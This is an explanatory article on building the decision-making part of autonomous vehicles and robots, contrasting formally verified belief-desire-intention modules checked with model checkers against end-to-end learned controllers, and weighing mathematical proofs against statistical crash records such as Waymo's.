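# Formally verified decision-making and end-to-end learned control in autonomous systems

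## Two ways to build the part that decides

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its actions without a person deciding each one. Driverless cars, unmanned aircraft and planetary rovers are the usual examples, though most still leave some choices to people. In their textbook *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher distinguish such machines from merely adaptive ones using the example of a legged robot that crosses tarmac, ice and sand. If the robot takes shorter steps on the ice, it is adapting. It counts as autonomous once it can also leave its straight path to examine something of interest.

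Engineers have two main ways to build the part that makes such choices. Some use a separate decision-making module, which picks among high-level actions such as overtaking or aborting, and then try to prove mathematically that its choices obey written requirements. Others train a single model, called an end-to-end learned controller, to turn sensor readings into a trajectory or a control command without a separately specified decision step. The two approaches differ, for example, when a car on a motorway comes up behind a slower one.

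### The layered car

In *Verifying autonomous systems* (2013), Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster describe three layers. The bottom layer is the hardware, meaning the sensors, engine and brakes. The middle layer is a control system that runs continuously and holds a speed or course. The top layer is the decision-making module, which sets the control system's targets. In an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot can fly to a chosen destination, and the decision-making module acts only when the destination changes or a fault occurs.

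An abstraction step between the sensors and the module translates continuous sensor data into a few discrete facts. The module receives the fact "safe", or an update that "safe" no longer holds, rather than a gap in metres and a closing speed.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, wrote such a module for the motorway car. It uses four beliefs, which in this literature are statements the module currently holds, whether or not they are true: the gap is safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is pressing the accelerator, and the driver is pressing the brake. The module starts with one goal, to drive at the speed limit. If it holds "safe" and the driver is pressing neither pedal, it orders acceleration, waits, and checks whether the car has reached the limit. If it no longer holds "safe", it orders braking.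 The driver can override the module's plans by pressing either pedal, but the module never orders acceleration unless it holds "safe".

The value of "safe" comes from a calculation outside the module, which Loos and colleagues had earlier proved sufficient to prevent a collision. The calculation compares where the two cars would stop if the leading car braked as hard as possible and the following car accelerated as hard as it could for its whole reaction time, then braked at only the guaranteed minimum rate.

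A second version of the program changes lanes. It follows the British Highway Code by keeping to the left lane and overtaking on the right. When a slower car appears ahead, the module switches from a "moving left" mode to an "overtaking" mode, waits until it holds "safe to the right", orders the lane change, and waits for confirmation that the car has changed lane before doing anything else. The design is attractive because it uses only seven yes-or-no facts, which have 128 possible combinations at any moment, few enough for a computer to work through. However, the module can't take account of anything about the traffic that those facts leave out. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticize conventional driving software in general on the same grounds, because its planning modules may work on abstractions that discard information the sensors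 had captured.

### The car that learns from recordings

An end-to-end learned controller in the same position takes in camera images, the car's speed and the intended route, often along with radar or laser readings. It outputs either a path for the next few seconds or steering and pedal commands. No part of it need correspond to "safe". The distance it keeps from the car ahead comes from its training, which usually has two stages.

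The first stage is imitation. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how a team at the chip company NVIDIA did this. They recorded about 72 hours of video from three cameras behind the windscreen, together with the driver's steering. They then trained a neural network to steer from each image, adjusting its numerical weights to shrink the squared difference between its steering and the driver's. A car trained only on these recordings would have drifted off the road, because competent drivers seldom supply examples of recovering from a mistake. So the team added images that showed the road as if the car had slid sideways or turned, and paired each with the steering that would bring it back within two seconds.

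On a typical drive in New Jersey the network steered about 98 per cent of the time, and it covered ten miles of a multi-lane highway with no human intervention. The 98 per cent excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another, and the remaining 2 per cent still amounts to more than a minute of human steering per hour. The network also had no output for speed, so in the motorway example it would have kept the car in its lane while somebody else controlled the gap ahead.

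The shifted images addressed one case of a general weakness. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that a model trained on expert driving meets situations the experts never got into, and its errors compound there. The recordings also contain few examples of rare and dangerous events. They conclude that imitation is a good way to get a first version but cannot by itself enforce safety over long stretches of driving.

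The second stage is therefore reinforcement learning. The model drives, mostly in simulation, and training shifts it towards behaviour that scores higher on a numerical reward. A simulator can repeat an abrupt cut-in a thousand times without hurting anyone. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, list wider safety margins, smoothness and fewer human interventions among the things developers reward. They think this stage could make a model safer than the people it first copied. They may be right, but this is an expectation about the method, and Xu and colleagues give reasons for caution: training can take millions of interactions, a single score has to represent safety, comfort, efficiency and legality, and a simulator never fully matches the road. The author of the layered car can write the rule "never accelerate unless safe", whereas the trainer of the end-to-end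 car penalises short gaps and then has to test what the trained model does.

There are good reasons to train a network on the whole driving task. Bojarski and colleagues argue that engineers choose intermediate tasks such as lane detection partly because people find them easy to interpret, and that success at those tasks does not guarantee the best driving. Such a network can learn whatever internal features help it drive. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that the variety of road situations has no practical limit, so nobody can write a rule for each.

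### Three things called "end-to-end"

The term "end-to-end" has broadened. In its narrow sense, it means a single network that turns camera images into steering commands, like NVIDIA's. Bojarski and colleagues, who built that network, write that one cannot cleanly separate the part that extracts features from the part that steers.

Many current systems do have recognisable parts. UniAD, a much-cited research model, has components for detecting and tracking vehicles, mapping, predicting motion and planning, all organised to improve the final plan. Guan and colleagues count it as end-to-end because its structure is learned and serves the planning objective. An engineer can look at UniAD's predicted path for the slower car, which was not possible with the 2016 network. But the planner that uses this prediction is still a trained network, and no written rule connects the prediction to the plan.

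A newer group of models takes in or produces language. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) faults purely visual models for offering no principled way to inspect their reasoning or to direct them with explicit commands. According to *BLUE* (2026), many of the language models generate a description of the scene or a chain of reasoning before the control output. On the motorway that might read "slower car ahead, right lane clear, overtake", which looks much like the beliefs of the layered car. But a language model learns the link between sentence and trajectory, whereas the layered car's program fixes which action follows from which belief. Xu and colleagues list invented content and a weak connection between verbal reasoning and precise control among the unsolved problems.

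### A short history

Both approaches are decades old. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network at Carnegie Mellon University that steered a converted van using a coarse camera image of 30 by 32 points and an even coarser laser range image. The network had 29 intermediate units and 45 output units, one for each possible curve of the van's path. After training on 1,200 computer-generated road images, it drove 400 metres through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. A hand-written program had driven the same course twice as fast on a faster computer, but it had taken many months of work to reach that performance, while the network trained in half an hour. Pomerleau attributed this difference to letting the data, rather than the programmer, determine which features of the image mattered.

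Progress was slow after that. In a later American military research project, the forerunner of NVIDIA's 2016 system, a radio-controlled car crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings.

The layered designs developed separately, out of control engineering. Dennis and colleagues trace them from the 1990s, when Kohn and Nerode used knowledge-based software agents as planners, to agents that controlled spacecraft, unmanned aircraft and robots. Earlier, engineers had often combined decisions and physical control in a hybrid automaton, a mathematical model in which each discrete mode has its own differential equations. These models became hard to read and slow to analyse as the decisions grew more complicated, so engineers separated the decisions out.

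Companies developing self-driving passenger cars have lately been moving toward end-to-end learning. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network, and both Rivian and a partnership of NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz planned supervised systems for 2026. The British company Wayve (2026), which describes its technology as based on end-to-end AI, began supervised rides on Uber in London on 3 September. A few hours later, according to The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*, Tesla put a few driverless Cybercabs on the road for paying customers in Austin, at a launch closed to the press. Lambert (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* that Mercedes-Benz signed a production deal for Wayve's software later that month. In supervised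 services, a person watches and must be ready to take over, so these services are not yet evidence of what the software does alone.

### Specifications and proofs

Dennis and Fisher use "verification" for checking that a product matches its specification, and "validation" for checking that it meets the real need. A specification is a precise statement, usually in logic, of what a component must always or never do. Formal verification uses proof or exhaustive search to show that the component, or a model of it, meets the specification in every case covered, whereas ordinary testing tries only some of the cases.

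Such statements rely mostly on two logical operators, which describe one possible history of the car as a sequence of moments. "Always p", written □p, holds if p is true at every moment of the sequence. "Eventually p", written ◇p, holds if p is true at one moment or more. A specification normally needs both, since a car that never attempts to overtake would satisfy many safety rules but be useless. *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior* (2020) combines them for a lane change, requiring the car to always avoid collision and keep within the lane, and to eventually finish the manoeuvre. It also sets a time limit, because "eventually" alone would allow the car to finish arbitrarily late.

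Model checking is formal verification by automatic exploration of every reachable state. For the single-lane car, Dennis and colleagues checked this statement:

□(the car accelerates → the module believes "safe")

The four incoming facts have sixteen combinations, and the tool tried them in every order they could arrive in, including the odd case where the driver is reported to brake and accelerate at once. It ran on the program itself rather than on a simplified model of it. If the programmer had left the "safe" condition out of the plan that responds to the driver's accelerator, the tool would have found a history in which "safe" is absent, the driver presses the pedal and the module orders acceleration, and returned it as a counterexample. The search was exhaustive and found no counterexample, which constitutes the proof.

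Speeds and distances can take infinitely many values, so a search can't check them all. Engineers instead use theorem proving, in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof. For example, a single proof can show that a car moving at speed v and braking steadily at rate b stops within a distance of v²/2b, for every positive v and b. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) applies this technique to a car's decision and control module, using the proof tool KeYmaera X. Because the proof uses variables instead of a particular car's numbers, it can support the safety argument for many different cars.

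That work also shows that a modular system is not necessarily a verified one. Its modules were separate and explicitly written, but the proofs still revealed safety-critical edge cases caused by subtle changes in the decision logic. The conventional driving pipeline has distinct stages for perception, prediction, planning and control, so it is modular whether or not anyone has proved anything about it, and its stages may well contain trained networks.

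A decision-making component can be verifiable without being hand-written. A model checker needs a finite set of states and exact rules for moving between them, but any person or program can produce those rules. In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025), a robot uses model checking while it moves to plan how to avoid an imminent collision, so the search produces the plan and no programmer has to write it beforehand. Dennis and colleagues similarly propose that a module that learns new plans could check each one against its safety constraints. Researchers also try to verify neural networks directly, which raises different difficulties.

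### The argument for a verifiable decision-making module

A proof about the module does not by itself show that the car is safe, as the people who produce such proofs acknowledge. Dennis and colleagues assume that the calculation behind "safe" is correct, and rely on a separate analysis of the control system for what happens after an order to brake. They write that their guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". Showing that the car is safe requires a further argument with five premises, all of them necessary.

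1. One component makes all the safety-critical choices. On the motorway, no order to accelerate or change lane bypasses the decision-making module.
2. Engineers can check that component exhaustively. The combinations of facts, and the orders in which they arrive, are few enough to cover.
3. Engineers can write the requirements down correctly. "Accelerate only if safe" has to be the right rule, and there must be no missing rule about, say, a motorcycle between the lanes.
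4. The facts the component receives are true. When the module holds "safe", the gap really is long enough.
5. The actions it chooses have the expected physical effects. An order to brake slows the car at the rate the calculation assumed, on a wet road as well as a dry one.

Therefore the system is safe in the stated respects.

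## What a proof guarantees and what a track record guarantees

The five-premise argument shows that the car meets its requirements if every premise holds, but it doesn't give a crash rate. A company that operates a learned controller can usually offer a crash rate but no proof. It calculates the rate from the miles its cars drove and the crashes they had. An engineer can't convert one kind of guarantee into the other without further evidence.

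### Two forms of guarantee

A proof establishes that if its assumptions hold, a property holds in every case of the model. For the single-lane motorway car, the property is that the car accelerates only while the module believes "safe", and the cases are all the orders in which the four incoming facts can arrive. Some of the assumptions are environment assumptions, which are conditions on sensors, actuators or other road users that must hold for the proved result to apply. For example, the calculation behind "safe" assumes that the brakes always achieve their guaranteed minimum rate.

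Such a proof does not provide a failure rate. If the sensors wrongly report "safe" once in ten thousand miles, the car may hit something that often, even though the theorem about the module is still true. To get a crash rate, an engineer has to find out how often the assumptions fail, which cannot be learned from the proof.

A proof also applies only to the model that was verified. Many systems are too complex to verify directly (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, 2024), so engineers often verify a simplified model instead. In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), researchers used the proof tool KeYmaera X to prove that cars in a mathematical model never collide if they keep certain following distances. They then translated the model into Python code by steps that preserve the proof, and ran the code in a simulator with monitors that measured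 how closely the simulated cars agreed with the model. That agreement was measured, not proved, and the simulator itself only approximates a road.

A statistical guarantee is a bound on a failure rate, at a stated confidence, inferred from observed operation or tests. It has the form "at 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate is below p under conditions like those sampled". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that in classical statistics the 95 per cent describes the test. If the true failure rate were above p, the test behind the claim would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of finishing without a failure. The 95 per cent is easy to misread as the probability that the car is safe.

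Such a guarantee does not rule out any particular failure. A car that always drove into one kind of roadworks could still have a failure rate below p if it rarely encountered them.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability p of a failure, and that what happens in one mile has no influence on the next. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence this must be no more than one in twenty:

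(1 − p)ⁿ = 1/20

n = ln(20) / −ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p when p is small, and ln(20) is 2.996. A developer therefore needs about three million miles without a failure to show that a car fails less than once in a million miles.

The best-known use of this formula is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With p set to that rate, the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Reported injuries were about seventy times as common as deaths, so four million miles without an injury would be enough to show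 the same for injuries.

These figures are minimums because they assume that no failures occur. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with 96 deaths, before anyone could estimate that rate to within 20 per cent. The same 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive that far. At the time, Google's fleet, the forerunner of the robotaxi company Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

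In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure "just silly" because nothing limits a company to 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but a company with 100,000 cars on public roads has already released its product, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before release. Leahy and colleagues likewise object to relying on accident rates because people would have to live with unverified systems for a long time while the data came in.

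One compromise is to release the cars in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme by Bishop and colleagues called "confidence bootstrapping". A small early deployment limits the harm an unsafe car could do, and its failure-free miles raise the predicted chance that the next, larger stage will also pass without a failure. The public still bears some risk during the test, but less at the start, when the least is known about the cars' safety.

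The assumption that miles are independent is harder to fix. A very safe car would produce a long run without failures, but so could a less safe car whose successes tended to come in long streaks. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that a driverless fleet's miles are independent. As failure-free miles accumulate, these doubts eventually undermine the assessor's confidence that the cars are as safe as the average human driver.

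### A target of one death in a billion hours

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, set a much stricter target in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and assumed that society would accept machines only if they were a thousand times safer, with one fatal accident per billion hours. They estimated that showing this rate would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, which is a billion hours at 30 miles per hour.

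That figure is too low for 95 per cent confidence, which by the 3/p rule requires three billion hours, or 90 billion miles. A lemma in the same paper shows that a car with probability p of an accident in each hour has at least a 13 per cent chance of completing 1/p hours without one. The exact chance is close to 37 per cent, so a test of that length would often fail to distinguish a car that misses the target from one that never crashes.

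In a message that Jones quotes, the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini recalls that he and Bev Littlewood made a similar argument about airliners in 1993, using the same target of one accident in a billion hours. They found that the flying an aircraft does before certification added almost nothing to the confidence engineers could already claim.

A test fleet could not drive ninety billion miles, but Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, so one company's software would cover that distance in about eleven days if it drove every car in the country. The target is hard to validate because the software would have to be on the road, unchanged, before anyone had the evidence for it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing a single line of planning code could introduce a new failure, so the mile count would have to restart from zero. They are less worried about sensing,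 because engineers can run a new perception system on old recordings. Recordings are much less useful for testing planning, because other drivers respond to what the car does.

A simulator could supply billions of miles without endangering anyone, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the driving software. A simulator might predict the accident rate of one version of the software almost perfectly. If the next version very occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash, the simulator will miss the crash unless it models people's reactions to that behaviour. This is a good argument against using a simulator to establish a one-in-a-billion failure rate, but a weaker one against using it to find mistakes, which doesn't require reproducing every human reaction.

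They propose replacing most of the mileage with a proof that the car keeps to a set of safe-distance rules and so never causes an accident.

### Waymo's record

Driverless taxis have since produced a record long enough to test some of these claims. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The underlying data, which Waymo publishes with a list of the individual crashes, cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for the human benchmark. They had about three crashes in which somebody was seriously injured or killed, 95 per cent fewer than the 58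 or so expected at the benchmark rate.

Any such comparison depends on how analysts adjust the human crash data. Waymo has to report even minor contact, while many human crashes are never reported to the police. The company therefore raises the human injury rate, using a federal estimate that police reports miss 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day, though crash rates are generally higher late at night.

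*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, reached a similar result. It was conducted at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, and compared federal crash reports for driverless cars with police records for human drivers. According to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026), the study covered about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. For all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, the reduction was 68 per cent. That reduction ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate.

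The evidence on injuries is strong. This kind of comparison was not feasible in 2016, but two separate analyses have now found a large difference.

The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Waymo writes that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it gives no separate figure for fatal crashes. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths on average, and to none about 5 per cent of the time by chance alone, so even a record without a single death would barely reach the usual threshold for significance. The low number of crashes with serious injury or death is encouraging, but a car could in principle prevent many serious injuries without preventing as many deaths. Waymo also cites a simulated reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the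 drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The doubts about simulated human reactions apply to these results too.

The record is also not conclusive evidence for end-to-end learned control, because Waymo's cars do not rely on a purely end-to-end controller. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that a single network from camera to steering risks failures that nobody can explain. A separate onboard layer in Waymo's cars checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The design might still count as end-to-end under Guan and colleagues' broad definition, which allows safety filters. But the crash figures don't show how the learned driver would have performed without the checks. They also don't show that a proof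 made the cars safer, since Waymo describes the checking layer as AI-based too.

A crash count also mixes software errors with other causes. Waymo counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed the 45 most serious crashes over several months of 2025, and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault began when a wheel came off. The figures therefore measure the safety of the whole taxi service, including its sensors, its maps and the staff who advise cars remotely. This is useful to passengers, but an engineer comparing two ways of building the decision-making part needs a narrower measure.

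### When the software changes

If the motorway car's developers rewrite one of the module's plans, the old proof no longer applies. They can then run the model checker on the new program, which takes computing time instead of miles of driving.

If the team retrains the perception network without changing the module, the proof about the module still holds. But the car may have become more dangerous, because the new network may wrongly report "safe" more often. The team has to check the environment assumptions again, and for a trained network that check will probably be statistical.

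After each software update, it is unclear which earlier miles still count towards a track record. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software. Waymo's figures combine all versions since its driverless service began. The company replies that recent miles make up most of the total, that dividing the data would weaken the statistics, and that it tests each new release separately before using it. These points are reasonable, but the 82 per cent is still an average over versions, and the current version may be better or worse. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, made this objection to Sataua.

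Zhao and colleagues offer a method, conservative Bayesian inference, that neither discards old evidence nor accepts all of it. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and revises it as evidence arrives. A full prior usually contains guesses that nobody can justify. The conservative method requires only a limited belief that the assessor can defend, and then uses the least favourable prior compatible with that belief.

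Take an assessor who is 90 per cent confident, before any road testing, that a car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. Call that target rate ε, and the human death rate p. In the least favourable case, the car only just meets the target if it meets it at all, and otherwise its death rate is just above p. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is

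0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ]

This reaches 95 per cent confidence after 69 million miles, a quarter of what Kalra and Paddock required. But an assessor who starts with only 10 per cent confidence in the target needs 476 million miles, considerably more than they required. Failure-free driving cannot justify a claim stricter than the target in either case.

The saving therefore depends on where the initial 90 per cent comes from, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that a proof can help supply it. Many cars have simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a controlled stop. The assessor can then ask what fraction of similar systems, with similar proofs, turned out after long use to have no safety faults. A proof alone gives no failure rate, but the past performance of proved systems can help to estimate one. This may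 be hard in practice, because few driverless cars have comparable predecessors with decades of use. Strigini, who helped to develop the method, accepts in his message that confidence after safe driving "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it".

The same method applies to a new version. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million miles it needed without a death, and the company replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident, B needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent it needs about 170 million, which is more than A needed. B can need more because the assessor had a direct belief about A's safety, but believes only that B is probably no worse than A. Beyond a certain point, more miles without a death for A increase the number that B needs, because they make it more plausible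 that A was exceptionally safe and that B has lost some of that safety.

So the value of miles driven before a change depends on whether a company can justify 99 per cent confidence or only 80 per cent. For a small change to a program that people can read, 99 per cent may be defensible. For a retrained network, carrying evidence over is probably infeasible, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, because engineers can't explain the model well enough.

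### New conditions and rare events

Driving conditions can also change while the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. In its example, adverse situations make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving. The paper uses this difference to motivate 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter situations without a failure then provide only as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. Further winter evidence helps less and less because it cannot remove the remaining doubt about whether summer is more dangerous. Reusing summer evidence for winter would be harder, since a company that tested in summer would have little reason to believe that winter was no more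 dangerous.

A good safety record on surface streets does not rule out failures on freeways, as Waymo's freeway service shows. Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets because its cars have driven relatively few freeway miles. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame on 5 November 2026. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Similar events in May had already led to corrective changes. The department barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The three cars at one closure also illustrate the problem with assuming that failures are independent, since cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place.

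Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. If so, the incidents do not change its injury statistics. A statistical guarantee covers only the kinds of failure someone chose to count, and it weights each situation by how often it occurs, so a serious defect that appears once in 100 million miles hardly affects the total.

A proof covers rare cases as fully as common ones, as long as both are in the model. But if a car's decision module doesn't represent construction closures, the car can drive into one even though every theorem about the module holds. Leahy and colleagues call such omissions "unknown unknowns", and note that designers can't model what they don't know about. Road driving exposes a car to situations its designers never thought of, which they can then add to the model and prove something about.

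## Proving that a system never chooses what it believes to be unsafe

The second premise of the argument for a verifiable module is that engineers can check the module exhaustively. Dennis and colleagues developed a method for this and tried it on three systems: the motorway car, a rescue robot and a group of satellites. The robot and the satellites show more clearly how the method works and how quickly the computing time grows.

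### Beliefs, goals, intentions and plans

The method is meant for modules written as belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programs that explicitly store their beliefs, goals (the "desires") and intentions. A belief is just an entry in a list of facts, which an engineer can print. An intention is a goal for which the program has already selected a plan.

The programmer writes the plans in advance. In Gwendolen, the BDI programming language that Dennis and colleagues used, each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is usually a new belief or goal. The guard is a condition on the program's beliefs that must hold for the plan to start. The body is a sequence of steps that can add or remove beliefs and goals or send an order to the control system. In the motorway car's plan for accelerating, the trigger is the goal of driving at the speed limit, and the guard requires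 the program to hold the belief "safe" and to believe that neither pedal is pressed. After an accident, an investigator could trace an action back to the beliefs and goal that led to it. A model checker can inspect the same beliefs and goals at any moment of a run.

The rescue robot has a simpler job than the car. An earthquake has brought down a building, and the robot searches the rubble for one buried person. The site is a grid of three by three squares, and the robot's sensor detects a person only in the square where the robot is. The robot starts with the goal of being able to leave, and its program works roughly like this:

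- If the robot is not yet in any square, go to one that it has not checked.
- If it sees nobody in its square and other squares remain unchecked, record this square as empty and go to one of the others.
- If it sees nobody and no other square remains, record this square as empty.
- If it sees the person, record "found" and send the location to a second robot, which lifts rubble.
- If the whole area is empty, record that it can leave.

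The program derives the belief that the whole area is empty from a rule, since it has no sensor for this. The rule applies when the program has recorded every square as empty.

### Running the program through every history

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), the model checker for Gwendolen programs, runs a program on a modified version of the software that normally executes Java code. This version can save the program's state, follow one continuation to its end, then return to the saved state and follow a different one. AJPF does this before deployment, as *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out, so the checking never slows the robot.

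AJPF can check the robot's program without a simulated building. Whenever the program requests sensor information, a small stand-in for the outside world randomly determines whether the robot sees a person. An ordinary run would follow only one of the two outcomes, but the model checker follows both. It therefore covers every possible sequence of sightings, including those in which the robot sees somebody in the first square, only in the second, or never.

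A larger module receives more facts, which the engineers must first identify. In the designs that Dennis and colleagues studied, every fact from the sensors passes through the abstraction step, so they read that step's code and listed each fact it could add or remove. As with the motorway car, the checker then supplies these facts in all combinations, including physically impossible ones. A requirement that holds in all of the resulting histories also holds in those that can really occur. However, including the impossible combinations makes the search longer and sometimes produces a counterexample that could never happen on a road.

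At each state, the checker tests the requirement, which can refer to the module's beliefs, goals, intentions and latest action. In the formulas below, B means "the module believes".

### From the world to the module's beliefs

An ordinary safety requirement is about the world. It has the form □¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens. To check this, engineers need a model of everything that could make "bad" true, including the road surface and the other drivers. Dennis and colleagues replace it with a requirement about the module:

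□B ¬bad

They paraphrase this as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but the formula is stronger than that. Under □B ¬bad, the module must always believe that nothing bad is happening, whereas "never believes bad" would be □¬B bad, which a module with no beliefs about danger would satisfy. The motorway requirement is of the stricter kind. It requires the belief "safe" before acceleration, so a module with no information about the gap ahead must not accelerate. A rule that only required the absence of the belief "unsafe" would permit acceleration in that case.

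Requirements that something good must eventually happen change in the same way, from ◇good to ◇B good.

The change makes the problem finite, because the module has a limited number of beliefs and choices, while the world can respond to them in unlimited ways. It also makes assumptions explicit. An engineer who models the whole car and its surroundings has to simplify, and other people (and sometimes the engineer) may not notice the simplifications buried in the model. The belief version leaves the world out, so anyone who wants a conclusion about the world has to state the missing assumptions separately. This version also suits software that replaces a pilot or driver, because an examiner can ask whether the module makes the choices a competent person would make with the same information.

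The proof no longer guarantees anything about the effects of the system's choices. A car can satisfy □B ¬bad up to the moment it crashes if its belief is false or its brakes fail.

A recent example shows how large the gap can be. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, wrote a Gwendolen agent for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. It has to stop the robot immediately when an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres. They used AJPF to prove this:

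□(B too close → ◇B stopped)

The agent's only plan is to order a stop when it receives "too close" and then add the belief "stopped", without waiting for a sensor to confirm that the wheels have stopped. The proof would therefore hold even if the motors failed to respond. It would also hold if the robot stopped a minute later, because the proof had to use "eventually" in place of "immediately". Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which arises because AJPF cannot express explicit times.

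The inputs also need to be chosen carefully. The published extract of the checking environment generates "stopped" at random but never generates "too close". If the full environment also left out "too close", the checker would never test the situation the requirement covers, and the requirement would hold trivially. The best evidence that this robot stops comes from laboratory tests, in which it stopped every time an obstacle was moved into its path while it was driving.

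### Finding the buried person

Dennis and colleagues proved two statements about the rescue robot. The first is that it never gives up early:

□(B can leave → (B found ∨ B area empty))

The second is that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has been in every square. On the three-by-three grid this means nine separate claims, one for each square:

□¬B human → (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2))

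AJPF proved both automatically. Neither says that the robot finds anybody, since both are entirely about its beliefs. To reach that conclusion, they added three assumptions:

- Correct sensors: the robot believes it sees a person if, and only if, it is in the same square as the person.
- Correct movement: the robot believes it is in a square if, and only if, it really is there.
- A stationary human: the person is in one of the squares and never leaves it.

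Suppose the person is in the middle square, and assume for contradiction that the robot never believes it sees a person. By the second proved statement, the robot eventually believes it is in the middle square. Its movement is correct, so it really is there, and the person is still there because the person has not moved. The correct sensors then make the robot believe it sees a person, which contradicts the assumption. So at some moment the robot believes it sees a person, and since the sensors are correct, the two are then in the same square. The same reasoning applies to the other eight squares. A general-purpose logic program derived the result automatically for this grid.

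The argument breaks down if the person can crawl. Suppose the robot checks the top left square, correctly records it as empty and moves on. The person then crawls into that square from one the robot has not yet reached, which makes that record false. The robot visits the remaining squares, finds nobody, records all nine as empty and leaves. Its sensors and motors have worked perfectly, and both proved statements hold, since the robot has visited every square and left only once it believed the area was empty. The argument fails at the step from "the robot is in the person's square" to "so is the person".

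The "correct movement" assumption requires the robot's belief about its position to be true at every moment. The program records the new square just before it orders the move, so on a real robot the belief would be false until the move finished. This does no harm on an idealised grid, but an engineer who compares the written assumption with the program can see why a real robot should take its position from its sensors.

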